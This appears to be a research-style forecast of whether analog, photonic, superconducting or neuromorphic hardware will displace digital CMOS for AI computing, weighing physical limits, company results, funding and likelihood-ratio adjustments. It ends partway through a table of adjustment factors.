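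CMOS is still far from its physical limits. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit. Tye and colleagues report an estimate that a 32-bit digital multiplication and addition uses about a thousand gates and so needs at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses about 80,000 times that for a simpler 8-bit multiplication. Real circuits cannot get close to the limit because they have to charge wires and keep signals well above the noise.

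*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a more practical estimate. It adds up the minimum energy for switching transistors, charging wires and leakage, and concludes that CMOS could become roughly 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, reaching that limit would take about 16 years, until around 2039. The estimate is very uncertain, and economic limits may arrive sooner, but it gives no reason to expect efficiency gains to stop before 2035.

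Optical hardware has a lower theoretical minimum energy use, since interference between light waves need not erase any information. Tye and colleagues discuss a proposed optical network that could in theory use as little as 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for a multiplication and addition. Supplying the weights electrically would raise this to at least 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or 20,000 times as much. That is still 1/250 of the H100's figure, so the physical limits allow an advantage if engineers can reduce the hardware's other energy use.

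Of the four arguments, slower silicon has the most effect on the chance of displacement, because several past challengers lost a real lead as silicon improved. Slower silicon would not have saved optical logic, however, and it does not solve today's problems of small arrays and conversion overhead. The expected slowdown in AI chips has also barely begun. A factor of 1.5 for levels 3 and 4 allows for a good chance that the slowdown arrives in the 2030s. A factor of 1.3 is enough for a niche product, which can survive without overtaking silicon generally.

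### Electric power as a limit on data centres

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and projected about 945 for 2030. Computing capacity is growing much faster than this projected electricity use. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and chips became 40% more efficient each year, power use would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Supporters of new hardware conclude that buyers will soon have to choose chips by their energy use.

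When power is plentiful, it is a small part of the cost of owning and running a chip. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $700 a year, or $3,500 over five years. A challenger that used no electricity would cut the combined cost of chip and power by about 10%, and a price about 12% higher would cancel the saving.

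If a site has 100 megawatts and cannot get more, hardware that does twice as much work per joule doubles the site's output. The operator could pay considerably more for each chip and still be better off. The energy savings of analog or photonic hardware would be most valuable under such a power limit, which did not apply to most earlier challengers. However, heat limited the bipolar mainframes that CMOS replaced, so a similar limit has helped a new technology before.

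But the limit applies to the whole site's energy, so Amdahl's law applies as well. If multiplication uses 30% of that energy, eliminating its share would let the site do 1.43 times as much work. Operators could get part of that gain from the chips they already own. Karfakis and colleagues model a chip's energy per operation as proportional to the square of its voltage, so cutting the voltage by 15% would save about 28% of that energy but slow the clock. An operator with spare chips and too little power might well accept the slower clock.

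Companies can add generators, batteries and grid connections within a few years, whereas a new type of computing hardware may need a decade or more. A power shortage in 2027 therefore does little for a product that arrives in 2035, unless the shortage lasts. It also encourages makers of digital chips to focus on efficiency. A factor of 1.2 seems reasonable at every level, and a larger one would be justified if power remained scarce well into the 2030s.

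### Applying the factors together

Multiplying all four factors gives 4.1 for levels 1 and 2 and 2.3 for displacement. Both are too high because the arguments overlap. Slower transistors are one reason power is scarce, and low precision helps only if there is a matrix multiplication to apply it to. Combined factors of about 3 and 1.8 are more defensible.

A forecaster who has already raised a challenger's odds for meeting the four conditions common to past winners should not also apply these factors in full. The large market for matrix multiplication is much the same evidence as a badly served first market, and slower silicon is much the same evidence as an incumbent near its limit.

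The factors also apply unequally to the four families. Analog in-memory computing benefits most, because it can avoid reading weights from memory as well as multiply efficiently. The multiplication argument helps photonic computing only if engineers can build much larger arrays. Superconducting logic is digital, so it avoids the overhead of analog conversion but gets no particular benefit from tolerance of errors. The arguments for it are slower silicon and scarce power, and the energy needed for refrigeration weakens the power argument. For neuromorphic hardware, the multiplication and precision arguments apply mainly to chips that compute with analog arrays, and those chips have the same conversion overhead as any other analog design.

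## What today's analog, photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic companies have delivered

No company in the four families has clearly reached level 1, a niche product with at least ten independent buyers. The closest is Lightelligence, a Shanghai company selling computer cards that use light to do multiplication.

Company announcements often mix published measurements, products on sale, customer use and targets for hardware that does not exist yet. The table separates them. It covers the photonic developers as of late 2026 and the others as of the end of 2025, so launches or closures since then could change some of the later rows.

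| Developer | Main published result | On sale | Independent use | Target | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Standard neural networks run with light | Optical links only | None known for computing | Photonic computing from 2030 | None yet |
| Lightelligence | Fast solving of optimisation problems | Computing cards | Some buyers, regular use unclear | Card for large language models | None yet |
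| Microsoft | Optical computer with 256 weights | No | None | Up to 2 billion weights | None yet |
| IBM (analog) | Speech model with 45 million weights | No | None | No product announced | None yet |
| Mythic | Analog flash processor | Evaluation cards from 2021 | Unclear | Successor chips | None confirmed |
| EnCharge AI | Analog test chips | Early access | Unclear | Volume sales | None yet |
| imec (superconducting) | Separate circuit components | No | None | Complete processors | None yet |
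| Snowcap Compute | None | No | None | First chip by end of 2026 | None yet |
| Extropic | Small random-bit circuits | Development kits | Trials | Larger chip in 2026 | None yet |
| Unconventional AI | None | No | None | Analog AI computer | None yet |
| Rain AI | Early analog prototypes | No | None | None, sought a buyer in 2025 | None |
| Intel Loihi 2, BrainChip | Digital neuromorphic chips | BrainChip only | Some | – | Excluded |

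### Photonic processors in the laboratory

In April 2025 *Nature* published papers on two photonic processors, one from Lightelligence and one from its American rival Lightmatter. Earlier photonic processors had run only simple demonstrations, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. Lightmatter's ran standard neural networks unmodified. It recognised images with ResNet, classified film reviews with the language model BERT, played Atari games and wrote imitation Shakespeare.

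The processor has four photonic cores, each of which multiplies a list of 128 numbers by a 128-by-128 matrix. Electronic chips in the same package supply the control circuits. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports a speed of 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That speed corresponds to each core starting a new matrix multiplication 500 million times a second (4 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 500 million, counting each multiplication and each addition of two numbers as one operation).

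Accuracy was the main advance. An analog array handles a narrow range of values, but the numbers in a neural network vary widely. Lightmatter divides them into blocks and scales each block by its largest value, so a large number in one block does not reduce precision in the others. The processor also amplifies each result before an analog-to-digital converter reads it. For example, a converter that reads only whole units would read 0.4 as 0. With eightfold amplification, it receives 3.2 and reads 3, and dividing by 8 afterwards gives 0.375. Too much amplification would push the largest results out of the converter's range.

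On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the processor kept 97.8% of the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without retraining. The figure comes from a review by Lightelligence's own staff (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*).

The energy figures are less impressive. The published speed and power work out to 0.82 trillion operations per joule, compared with a nominal figure of about 1.45 trillion at 16 bits for an Nvidia H100. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* advertises 262 trillion operations per watt, about 320 times the published result. Even dividing the speed by the optical power alone gives only 41 trillion.

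Size is another obstacle. Each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres, according to Physics World, so one element of the matrix takes up about 0.02 square millimetres, including its share of the control circuits. At that density, a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, about the smallest that McMahon expects to be worthwhile, would cover about 2 square metres of chip. The team believes it can fit a 512 by 512 matrix on a single chip, but that would have only about 1/380 as many elements.

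Lightelligence's PACE processor has a smaller matrix, 64 by 64. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports that PACE contains more than 16,000 photonic components, runs at up to 1 gigahertz and completes a cycle in as little as 3 nanoseconds. At that clock rate it can perform about 8 trillion operations a second, compared with roughly 2,000 trillion for an H100 at 8 bits. PACE is therefore useful mainly where low latency matters more than throughput.

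The researchers chose such a task, the Ising problem, in which many two-way switches influence one another and the solver looks for the combination of settings with the lowest total energy. PACE multiplies the current settings by a matrix, updates them and repeats. Each step depends on the one before, so a large chip cannot save time by doing all the steps at once. A little noise helps because it can move the solver out of a poor solution. Liu and colleagues report that PACE had an average precision of 7.61 bits and solved these problems about a hundred times as fast as commercial GPUs. Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* mentions a 500-fold cut in delay, but that comparison is with small photonic circuits and single components.

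Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids most of the conversions between analog and digital form that burden other designs. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts with 16 tiny LEDs. Their light falls on a modulator that holds the weights, detectors add up the results, and analog electronics process the sums and send them back to the LEDs. One trip round the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. A converter reads the signals only after they settle, which takes about nine trips for a neural network.

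The machine has 256 weights with 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs sixteen small networks in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing slightly more accurately than a simple digital network of the same size. But a digital layer with 12,544 weights first reduced each image to 16 numbers, so light handled only a small part of the network. The machine also found the best solution to a 41-variable problem in settling financial trades. For a brain scan problem with more than 200,000 variables, the researchers used a digital simulation of the hardware instead.

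Microsoft's energy figure of 500 trillion operations per joule is a projection for a machine with 100 million weights, about 390,000 times as many as the present one. Kalinin and colleagues compare it with 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs, which would make the machine 111 times as efficient. But the design needs a kind of network that processes the same data repeatedly until its output stops changing, and on a digital computer such a network takes about nine times as long to run as an ordinary one. If an ordinary network could do the job equally well, the advantage would shrink to about twelvefold.

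University machines are smaller still. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fits in a standard equipment rack and works with common AI software but has nine inputs and three outputs.

### Sales of optical computers

Lightelligence's first prototype, Comet, recognised handwritten digits in 2019, and the company had built PACE by 2021, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Lightelligence Puts New Chip Through Its Paces*. It now sells a successor, PACE 2. Its revenue from optical computing in the first half of 2026 was 19.08 million yuan (about $2.8 million), according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published under the company's formal name, Shanghai Xizhi Technology. That was four times as much as a year earlier, but sales of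 optical links grew almost as fast, so computing's share of total revenue rose only from 22% to 24%.

Some of the computing revenue came from Gazelle, a product for evaluating the technology. The latest version of PACE 2 is a self-contained computer called LightCube. Its first installation runs the access-control system that hundreds of employees use at Lightelligence's own offices. The company plans to use LightCube next in its chip design work.

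KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* reports that the company had 44 commercial customers at the end of 2025, including customers for optical links as well as computing. Ten of them may well have bought optical computers for regular use within a year, which would mean photonic computing has already reached level 1. Until Lightelligence reports computing customers separately, a cautious forecaster should leave photonic computing below that level.

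Higher levels are much further away. Optical computing chips have less than 0.5% of mainland China's market for chips that run AI models, and the consultancy Frost & Sullivan projects 20% by 2040, according to China Daily (2026). Even a 20% share would reach a tenth of the world's AI computation only if mainland China had at least half of that computation. Lightelligence has designed its next card, PACE 3, for large language models. It has received the photonic chip from the factory but has not yet tested the complete system.

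Bell Labs had an optical processor running in 1990, several years after inventing its optical switch, but never turned it into a product. Lightmatter and Lightelligence were both founded in 2017. By 2025, Lightmatter had run useful neural networks with light, and Lightelligence was selling computing hardware. They got further partly because they attempted an easier task, using light only to multiply, whereas Bell Labs wanted general-purpose optical logic.

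### From computing with light to carrying data

Several companies that set out to compute with light now mainly use it to connect digital chips. Luminous Computing, founded in 2018 to do AI arithmetic with light, was the first to change course, turning to optical links soon after its first funding round in January 2019. Its chief executive, Marcus Gomez, told The Next Platform that Nvidia's A100 spent only 10 to 20% of its time computing and most of the rest moving data. On those figures, making the arithmetic instantaneous would speed up the chip by a factor of 1.11 to 1.25. Gomez thought optical computing might become important by 2030, at least in devices outside data centres. Some of the Luminous team went on to help found Enosemi, a maker of optical communication chips that AMD bought in May 2025, according to Cignal AI's *Optical Component Startup Tracker*.

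Lightmatter's change was more gradual. It introduced its photonic processor, Envise, in 2020 and its optical links, Passage, in 2021. In March 2024 MIT News' *Startup accelerates progress toward light-speed computing* still presented them as the company's first two products. When the *Nature* paper came out a year later, Lightmatter described connecting millions of chips as today's problem. Its roadmap now has new link products in 2026, 2027 and 2028, and photonic computing in 2030 or later, at least a decade after Envise.

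Salience Labs, a British company founded in 2021, grew out of research at Oxford and Münster. One of its staff co-wrote *A large scale photonic matrix processor enabled by charge accumulation* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Bente and colleagues, 2022). The company now makes switches that route light between computers without converting it to electrical signals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*, reports that it showed a 64-port switch in September 2026 but has not named a customer. Stanciuc does not say why the company moved to switches.

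Celestial AI's early product already did its arithmetic electronically, so a forecaster should not count the company as one that tried optical computing and gave up. SiliconANGLE (2022) described an accelerator called Orion that used light only to move data. Celestial AI (2022) called itself an "AI-accelerator company" at the time, and later sold the optical links without the accelerator. Its co-founder Preet Virk told imec that data movement, rather than computing, limited AI systems when the company started. The chipmaker Marvell (2026) completed its purchase of Celestial on 2 February 2026.

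*WAIC 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that even Lightelligence argued in July 2026 that the industry's main challenge had shifted from making chips faster to moving data. Newer companies often start with optical links. Volantis, which plans to deliver its first systems in 2027, uses light only between computing chips and memory, according to Photonics Online's *Volantis Raises $88M Series A To Demolish The AI Memory Wall*. Cignal AI lists 69 optical start-ups and describes only five as building computers or computing platforms. The five include Neurophos, which is developing optical hardware for running AI models, and Akhetonics, which wants to build an all-optical general-purpose processor. The list is meant for component makers, so it probably misses some computing companies.

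A move to optical links can be a success for a company and its investors, but it does not put photonic computing at level 2, because that level requires the new hardware to do part of the arithmetic and optical links do none. Photonic computing is not a failure at level 0 either, since several companies still have money to work on it.

They are still evidence against early success. The founders of Luminous and Lightmatter had strong reasons to want optical computing to work, but they concluded that customers needed something else first. By the time they explained this publicly, their companies' plans depended on optical links, so their accounts are not neutral. However, Lightelligence's sales support the same conclusion. Gallium arsenide and the optical devices of the 1980s also ended up in communications.

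But sales of optical links may pay for improvements in manufacturing and packaging that photonic processors could use later. According to KrASIA, more than half of Lightelligence's 410 patents and applications cover technology that can be used in both optical links and photonic processors. The moves into optical links therefore justify a lower probability for photonic computing by 2030, and perhaps by 2035, but have little bearing on the probability for 2040.

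### Analog in-memory computing

IBM has published the strongest measurements of analog chips running language and speech models, but it does not sell the chips. Its speech system held about 4,400 times as many weights as ETANN, Intel's analog neural chip of 1989.

Mythic's chips are ETANN's closest descendants, because they too store weights as electric charge in flash-type memory cells. Its M1076, announced in 2021, could hold about 80 million weights. The company ran out of cash in late 2022, despite having a working product, and restarted with new investment the following year. By the end of 2025 it was raising money for a new generation of chips.

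EnCharge AI, which grew out of research at Princeton, adds up charge on small metal capacitors instead of currents through memory cells. Factories can make these capacitors much more uniform than most analog memory devices, so results vary less from chip to chip. In May 2025 the company announced a chip called EN100, specified at 200 trillion operations a second on about 8 watts, and offered early access to selected developers. That figure is a nominal peak and does not measure performance on a customer's programs.

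Analog chips can now run useful neural networks, which ETANN could not. Commercially, however, ETANN's generation of analog neural chips reached level 1, and none of today's companies has clearly done so.

### Superconducting logic

The superconducting work is at an earlier stage. Researchers at imec have made superconducting wires, Josephson junctions and capacitors on the 300-millimetre wafers that commercial silicon factories use.

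Snowcap Compute, an American start-up that announced its plans in June 2025, claims that its processors will do about 25 times as much work per watt as the best current chips, even after allowing for refrigeration. This figure is a company target, and no published measurement of a processor supports it. Snowcap planned to make a first basic chip by the end of 2026, with complete systems to follow.

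By the end of its Josephson programme, IBM had run a signal path through three linked chips. Neither imec nor Snowcap had publicly shown as complete a system by the end of 2025, though both programmes are much younger. They have better materials than IBM's lead alloys and a type of logic that avoids IBM's reset errors. Other laboratories have used that logic to build small processors far faster than anything IBM ran. The large, fast superconducting memory that IBM never managed to build is still missing.

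### Neuromorphic and physics-based hardware

The most advanced neuromorphic chips are digital, so they do not count as challengers. In 2024 Intel delivered a research system with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips to Sandia National Laboratories. The Australian company BrainChip sells a digital neuromorphic processor called Akida for small devices. Its customers might be enough for level 1, but they would be evidence that a new architecture can find buyers, not that a new way of computing can.

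Extropic, an American start-up, makes circuits that use the natural electrical noise in transistors to produce random bits. Analog voltages set how often each bit is 1. This suits AI models that generate an image by drawing many random samples. In 2025 the company released a development kit with a small test chip and claimed that a larger system could use about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. That figure came from simulations of a simple task, generating small pictures of clothing.

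Unconventional AI, which the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao founded in 2025, aims to build analog circuits whose physical behaviour performs the computation directly. It had published no hardware results by the end of that year. Carver Mead's group had working analog chips in the 1980s, so Unconventional AI had not clearly gone beyond that group's work in hardware.

Rain AI began in 2017 with analog networks of memristors and later switched to digital in-memory designs. In 2025 it reportedly failed to complete a large funding round and looked for a buyer. Because it had already left analog computing, its financial trouble is weak evidence about whether analog hardware works. The earlier switch is more relevant, because Rain had a strong incentive to make memristors succeed and still chose digital circuits.

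## Whether money, large buyers and AI-assisted engineering change the odds

Rain AI could not raise the money it wanted in 2025, but some other challengers did better. Unconventional AI raised $475 million that December, before publishing any hardware results. Supporters of new hardware often argue that earlier challengers never had silicon's money or customers, and that the AI boom has changed this. The boom also pays for digital chips, so a forecaster has to ask whether it helps challengers more than it helps CMOS.

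### Funding of challengers, past and present

IBM's Josephson programme cost about $340 million in 2026 dollars, based on Mody's estimate adjusted for American consumer prices. The smaller AT&T and Sperry projects would add about $70 million if they lasted as long as IBM's. Japan's government laboratory spent about $410 million, adjusted the same way. That generation of superconducting computers therefore cost between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion, depending on how much Japanese companies spent.

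The table lists money raised since the start of 2024 by companies building hardware that computes without digital CMOS. Most figures are from Semiconductor Engineering's *Startup Funding*, a regular survey of chip start-ups. The others are from SiliconANGLE's *EnCharge raises $100M to accelerate the rollout of its energy-efficient edge AI* (2025) and *Optical Computing Company Arago Raises $26M in Seed Funding*.

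| Company | Hardware | Raised since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | Analog circuits | $475 million |
| Mythic | Analog in-memory computing | $125 million |
| Neurophos | Photonic computing | $110 million |
| EnCharge AI | Analog in-memory computing | $100 million |
| Normal Computing | Circuits that exploit random noise | $50 million |
| Arago | Photonic computing | $26 million |
| Snowcap Compute | Superconducting logic | $23 million |
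| Great Sky | Superconducting, brain-inspired chips | $14 million |
| Total | | $923 million |

The total is a minimum. Semiconductor Engineering also mentions a round of more than $100 million in 2024 for a maker of partly analog neuromorphic chips. Olix, a British company, raised $220 million for an optical processor that it describes as digital, which would count if light does the arithmetic. Adding these two rounds brings the total to about $1.24 billion. Including optical links would raise it much more. Ayar Labs raised $500 million for them in early 2026 and Lumilens more than $700 million that summer, according to Stanciuc, so the two together raised more than all eight companies in the table combined.

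Today's challengers have raised about as much in less than three years as the Josephson programmes cost over about twenty. At its peak, IBM's programme cost about $70 million a year in today's money. Unconventional AI could spend at that rate for almost seven years. In 2016 Mody doubted that any company or university could again sustain such an effort for 15 years. Venture capital has since supplied the money, although investors may not wait 15 years.

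Extra money sped up IBM's work. After the NSA began to share the cost, the team patented inventions about twice as fast as in the previous five years, but it still did not produce a working cache. Since the best-funded past challenger failed, generous funding is weak evidence that a new one will succeed. The comparison is more favorable to analog and photonic hardware, because Intel's neural chip and the Bell Labs optical processor came from small teams that probably had far less money than their successors do.

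### What the incumbent spends

Nvidia reported spending about $18 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026. At that rate, it spends the table's total in less than three weeks. TSMC spent about $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investments that year, much of it on data centres full of digital chips.

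These sums measure different things and should not be added together. Nvidia's research budget pays for software as well as chips, and the cloud companies' spending includes land and buildings. Some of the spending also helps challengers, since analog chips made in ordinary factories benefit from better silicon processes, and photonic processors need electronic control chips. Even so, doubling the challengers' funds would hardly narrow the gap.

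Investors in start-ups favour digital chips as well. In the first quarter of 2026, 80 chip companies raised $8.4 billion, by Semiconductor Engineering's count. The challengers Neurophos, Normal Computing and Great Sky received 2% of that, or under 5% with Olix included. Cerebras, which makes wafer-scale digital processors, raised $1 billion alone. Challengers did much better in the previous quarter, receiving $600 million of the $3 billion in Semiconductor Engineering's survey, but almost four fifths of their share went to Unconventional AI. In *FuriosaAI, Nuvacore, D-Matrix Join Chip Funding Spree*, Pau and Liu attribute investors' renewed interest in chips partly to Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, another maker of digital processors.

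The challengers' funds also look small compared with the cost of a finished product. Synopsys (2026), which sells chip-design software, estimates that designing one advanced AI chip costs $500 million to $875 million. A design typically needs two or three rounds of manufacturing, so a company spends $1 billion to $2.5 billion before it ships anything. A photonic or superconducting chip made on an older process should cost much less per round, but it may need more rounds because engineers understand the devices less well.

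### Optane and extreme ultraviolet lithography

Intel's Optane memory is a good test of what money can do without a sufficient advantage. Intel and Micron had said that its underlying technology, 3D XPoint, could be a thousand times as fast as flash. The first Optane drives, in 2017, responded about ten times as fast. Intel later sold Optane modules that fitted into the same slots as ordinary main memory. They were slower but cheaper per bit, and they kept their contents without power.

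Optane had to cost less than main memory to be worth buying, and Intel could make it cheaply only in large volumes. The memory analyst Jim Handy argued that Intel therefore had to sell it at a loss until sales grew. In 2020 the business had revenue of $392 million and an operating loss of $576 million, so Intel spent almost $2.50 for every dollar of sales. Micron gave up on the technology in 2021, when its under-used factory was costing it about $400 million a year. Intel followed in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

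Few challengers will have the advantages Intel had with its Optane memory. Intel owned the factories, made most of the server processors that Optane modules had to work with, and could afford years of losses. But ordinary memory kept getting cheaper, and programmers had to rewrite software to make full use of memory that kept its data through a power cut. Optane was not a challenger to digital CMOS, but an analog chip would face the same problem if it had to undercut GPUs on price before reaching high volume.

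Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows what long-term funding can achieve. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT projected the first images with the technique in the mid-1980s, more than thirty years before chipmakers used it in volume production. ASML, the only company that makes the machines, says its research took 17 years and more than €6 billion. That sum is more than seven times what the challengers in the table have raised in total, and it excludes the earlier work by governments and other companies.

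Much of the delay came from the light source. The machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a hot plasma that gives off ultraviolet light. Early machines produced around 10 watts of usable light, but chipmakers needed about 250 watts to print wafers quickly enough. Nobody could have been sure in 2010 that a 25-fold increase was attainable.

EUV, unlike the challengers, met a need that chipmakers already had. They were running out of ways to print smaller features with the older machines, so in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute about €1.4 billion to ASML's research and to buy 23% of its shares for another €3.9 billion. They could use the new machines for the most difficult layers of a chip and keep the rest of their process, so EUV improved digital CMOS instead of replacing it. Money on this scale can solve a hard physical problem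 when the largest customers want the solution and have no good alternative. Buyers of AI chips have a good alternative to new kinds of hardware, because digital chips are still improving.

Funding therefore gets a factor of about 1.3 for levels 1 and 2, because it lets more companies finish a product and look for a niche. The factor for displacement is 1, because the incumbent has gained at least as much from the same boom.

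### A few very large buyers

An AI chip company can now reach much of its market by persuading a handful of firms, whereas Cray Computer needed many separate customers to accept an unfamiliar machine. *Velaura AI raises $110mn for low-power AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Velaura, a start-up, is already in talks with three of the four largest cloud companies.

Large buyers can also afford to write their own software. If adapting a company's programs to a new chip costs $300 million and each chip then saves $3,000 over its life, the buyer breaks even at 100,000 chips. It gains $2.7 billion with a million chips but loses $270 million with 10,000. In the 1980s, hardly any customer bought enough computers to make this worthwhile.

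Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium show that this works for digital chips. Both companies wrote compilers that translate AI programs for their own hardware, so they could enter the market despite Nvidia's large body of software. Anthropic runs its models on both chips as well as on Nvidia's. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs, and Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for it. At the average performance of the TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, a million TPUs would equal 2.5 million H100s, so this one customer could account for more than half of what level 3 required in July 2026.

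But the same examples also count against challengers. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so a cloud company can save a great deal by designing an ordinary digital chip and having TSMC make it. A challenger has to beat that in-house chip as well as Nvidia's price. Amazon took about five years from announcing the first Trainium to running the 2025 cluster, even with a familiar technology and a guaranteed customer.

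Buyers can invest in a challenger without depending on it. Microsoft's investment arm joined the $110 million round for Neurophos, according to Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Fund Leads $110 Million Funding in Chip Upstart* (2026). Neurophos presents its processor as a drop-in replacement for GPUs, which would suit a cloud company, but a minority share of $110 million is a trivial expense for Microsoft and doesn't commit it to buying anything. Relying on one customer is also dangerous, as Cray Computer found when Livermore cancelled its order.

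Concentrated demand makes little difference to level 1, which requires ten independent customers. It matters more for levels 3 and 4, because one or two decisions could move a proven chip into mass use within a few years. A factor of 1.2 for displacement seems fair. It would be higher if the largest buyers had no digital chips of their own.

### AI systems as chip engineers

AI-assisted engineering has advanced furthest in software. Running a model on a new chip requires *kernels*, small programs that each perform one operation, such as matrix multiplication, efficiently on that chip. Experts used to spend weeks writing a difficult one. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a system at Meta, which writes kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for Meta's own AI chip, cut this to hours. The system produced correct kernels for all 250 problems in a standard test.

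This should weaken Nvidia's software advantage, which could help a new architecture, though all of Meta's target chips were digital. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven language models on writing kernels for Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei processors, and found that they did worse on platforms less common in their training data. A challenger's chip would be even less common there. Models have improved greatly since then and can learn from a manual, so the handicap is probably temporary. Programmers of an analog chip also have to keep a model accurate despite noise and drifting weights, which takes more than correct code.

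AI has also begun to improve digital CMOS circuits and the software that runs on them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an AI system found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and that Google put the simplified circuit into a forthcoming TPU. The system also sped up an important kernel for training Google's models by 23%.

Most of the investment in AI design tools also goes to digital design. Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million in two rounds, wants to automate every stage of chip design and hopes for a loop in which AI designs better AI chips and those chips train better AI. ChipAgents raised $71 million and claims a tenfold gain in productivity in writing and checking the code that describes digital circuits. By contrast, Maieutic Semiconductors, whose assistant helps engineers design analog chips, raised a $6 million seed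 round, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Analog designers still do much of their work by hand, so they may have more to gain per dollar if good tools arrive.

Goldman (2026), in *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*, describes Normal Computing as selling AI design help to chip companies while developing a new kind of processor. The company used its own software to design a chip that computes with random fluctuations, and has sent the design to be manufactured. This is the clearest example of AI tools helping a challenger, but the company's customers can use the same tools to improve digital chips.

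AI shortens design and programming more than it shortens physical experiments. Suppose a new digital chip takes two years of design and software work and one year of manufacturing and testing, while a new kind of device takes four years of the first and six of the second. If AI makes the design and software work four times as fast, the digital chip takes 1.5 years instead of 3, and the new device takes 7 instead of 10. Digital chips would then go through 4.7 generations in the time it takes to develop the new device, instead of 3.3.

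The challengers' main problems are physical. Engineers have to build memory cells to learn how their conductances drift, and an advanced wafer can take months to manufacture. AI can suggest materials and simulate devices, which reduces failed attempts, but no design tool can change the size of the flux quantum, which limited IBM's superconducting memory.

However, if AI eventually makes software and design very cheap for everyone, the remaining differences between chips will be physical, and a device with a large physical advantage would no longer lose because it lacks software. That could matter by 2040. For now, the effects on displacement roughly cancel, so the factor is 1. For levels 1 and 2, a factor of 1.1 is reasonable because a small company can now write the software for a niche product with fewer people.

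### When investors retreat

The boom may not last long enough for hardware that takes a long time to develop. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. Such a fall does not affect start-ups immediately, because they are spending money they have already raised. If Unconventional AI spent $150 million a year, its $475 million would last just over three years. The company has already used some of that money to buy the Israeli chip company NeuReality for cash and stock, according to *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development* (The Algemeiner, 2026).

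Mythic has been through a downturn before. It raised $70 million in May 2021, bringing its total to $165.2 million (Vision Systems Design, *Mythic Raises $70 Million in Series C Funding*, 2021). It ran out of cash in late 2022 and could raise only $13 million the following March. Its next large round, of $125 million, came 33 months later (SiliconANGLE, *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round*, 2025). At an improvement of 40% a year, digital chips became about 2.5 times as efficient in that time.

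Digital start-ups suffer in downturns as well. Graphcore, a British maker of AI processors, had raised about $700 million before SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than that. But Nvidia and TSMC can pay for research out of profits, whereas a challenger without sales has to return to its investors. A slump would also leave data centres with spare power and cheap second-hand GPUs, making an efficient but unproven chip less attractive. The largest challengers, though, raised their money shortly before the fall and may outlast a short one. A factor of 0.9 at every level allows for this risk.

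The adjustments multiply to about 1.3 for a niche product or component and 1.1 for displacement. A forecaster who has already raised the odds for the size of the AI chip market should leave out the 1.2 for large buyers, which lowers the displacement figure to 0.9. The boom makes a challenger somewhat more likely to sell a product but gives little reason to change the chance that one will replace digital CMOS.

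## Combining the evidence into a forecast

Based on the record, a new challenger has about a 6% to 13% chance of eventually displacing digital CMOS. Adjusting for the arguments about AI and for how long new hardware takes to develop gives about a 3% chance that any of today's four families will do a tenth of the world's AI computation by the end of 2035, and about 8% by the end of 2040.

### From a base rate to odds

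The worked example is a forecast of whether analog in-memory computing will reach level 3 by 2035. The starting estimate is 1 in 12 (8.3%, or odds of 1 to 11), based on the fourteen past challengers with each unfinished one counted as half a failure.

A *likelihood ratio* shows how strongly a piece of evidence favours success over failure. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the challenger will succeed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the challenger will fail. Nobody can measure these ratios from fourteen failures, so the values here are judgements.

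| Argument | Analog in-memory | Photonic | Superconducting | Neuromorphic and physics-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI workload | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Slower silicon | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Scarce power | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Money | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AI-assisted engineering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes of direction | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Product | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

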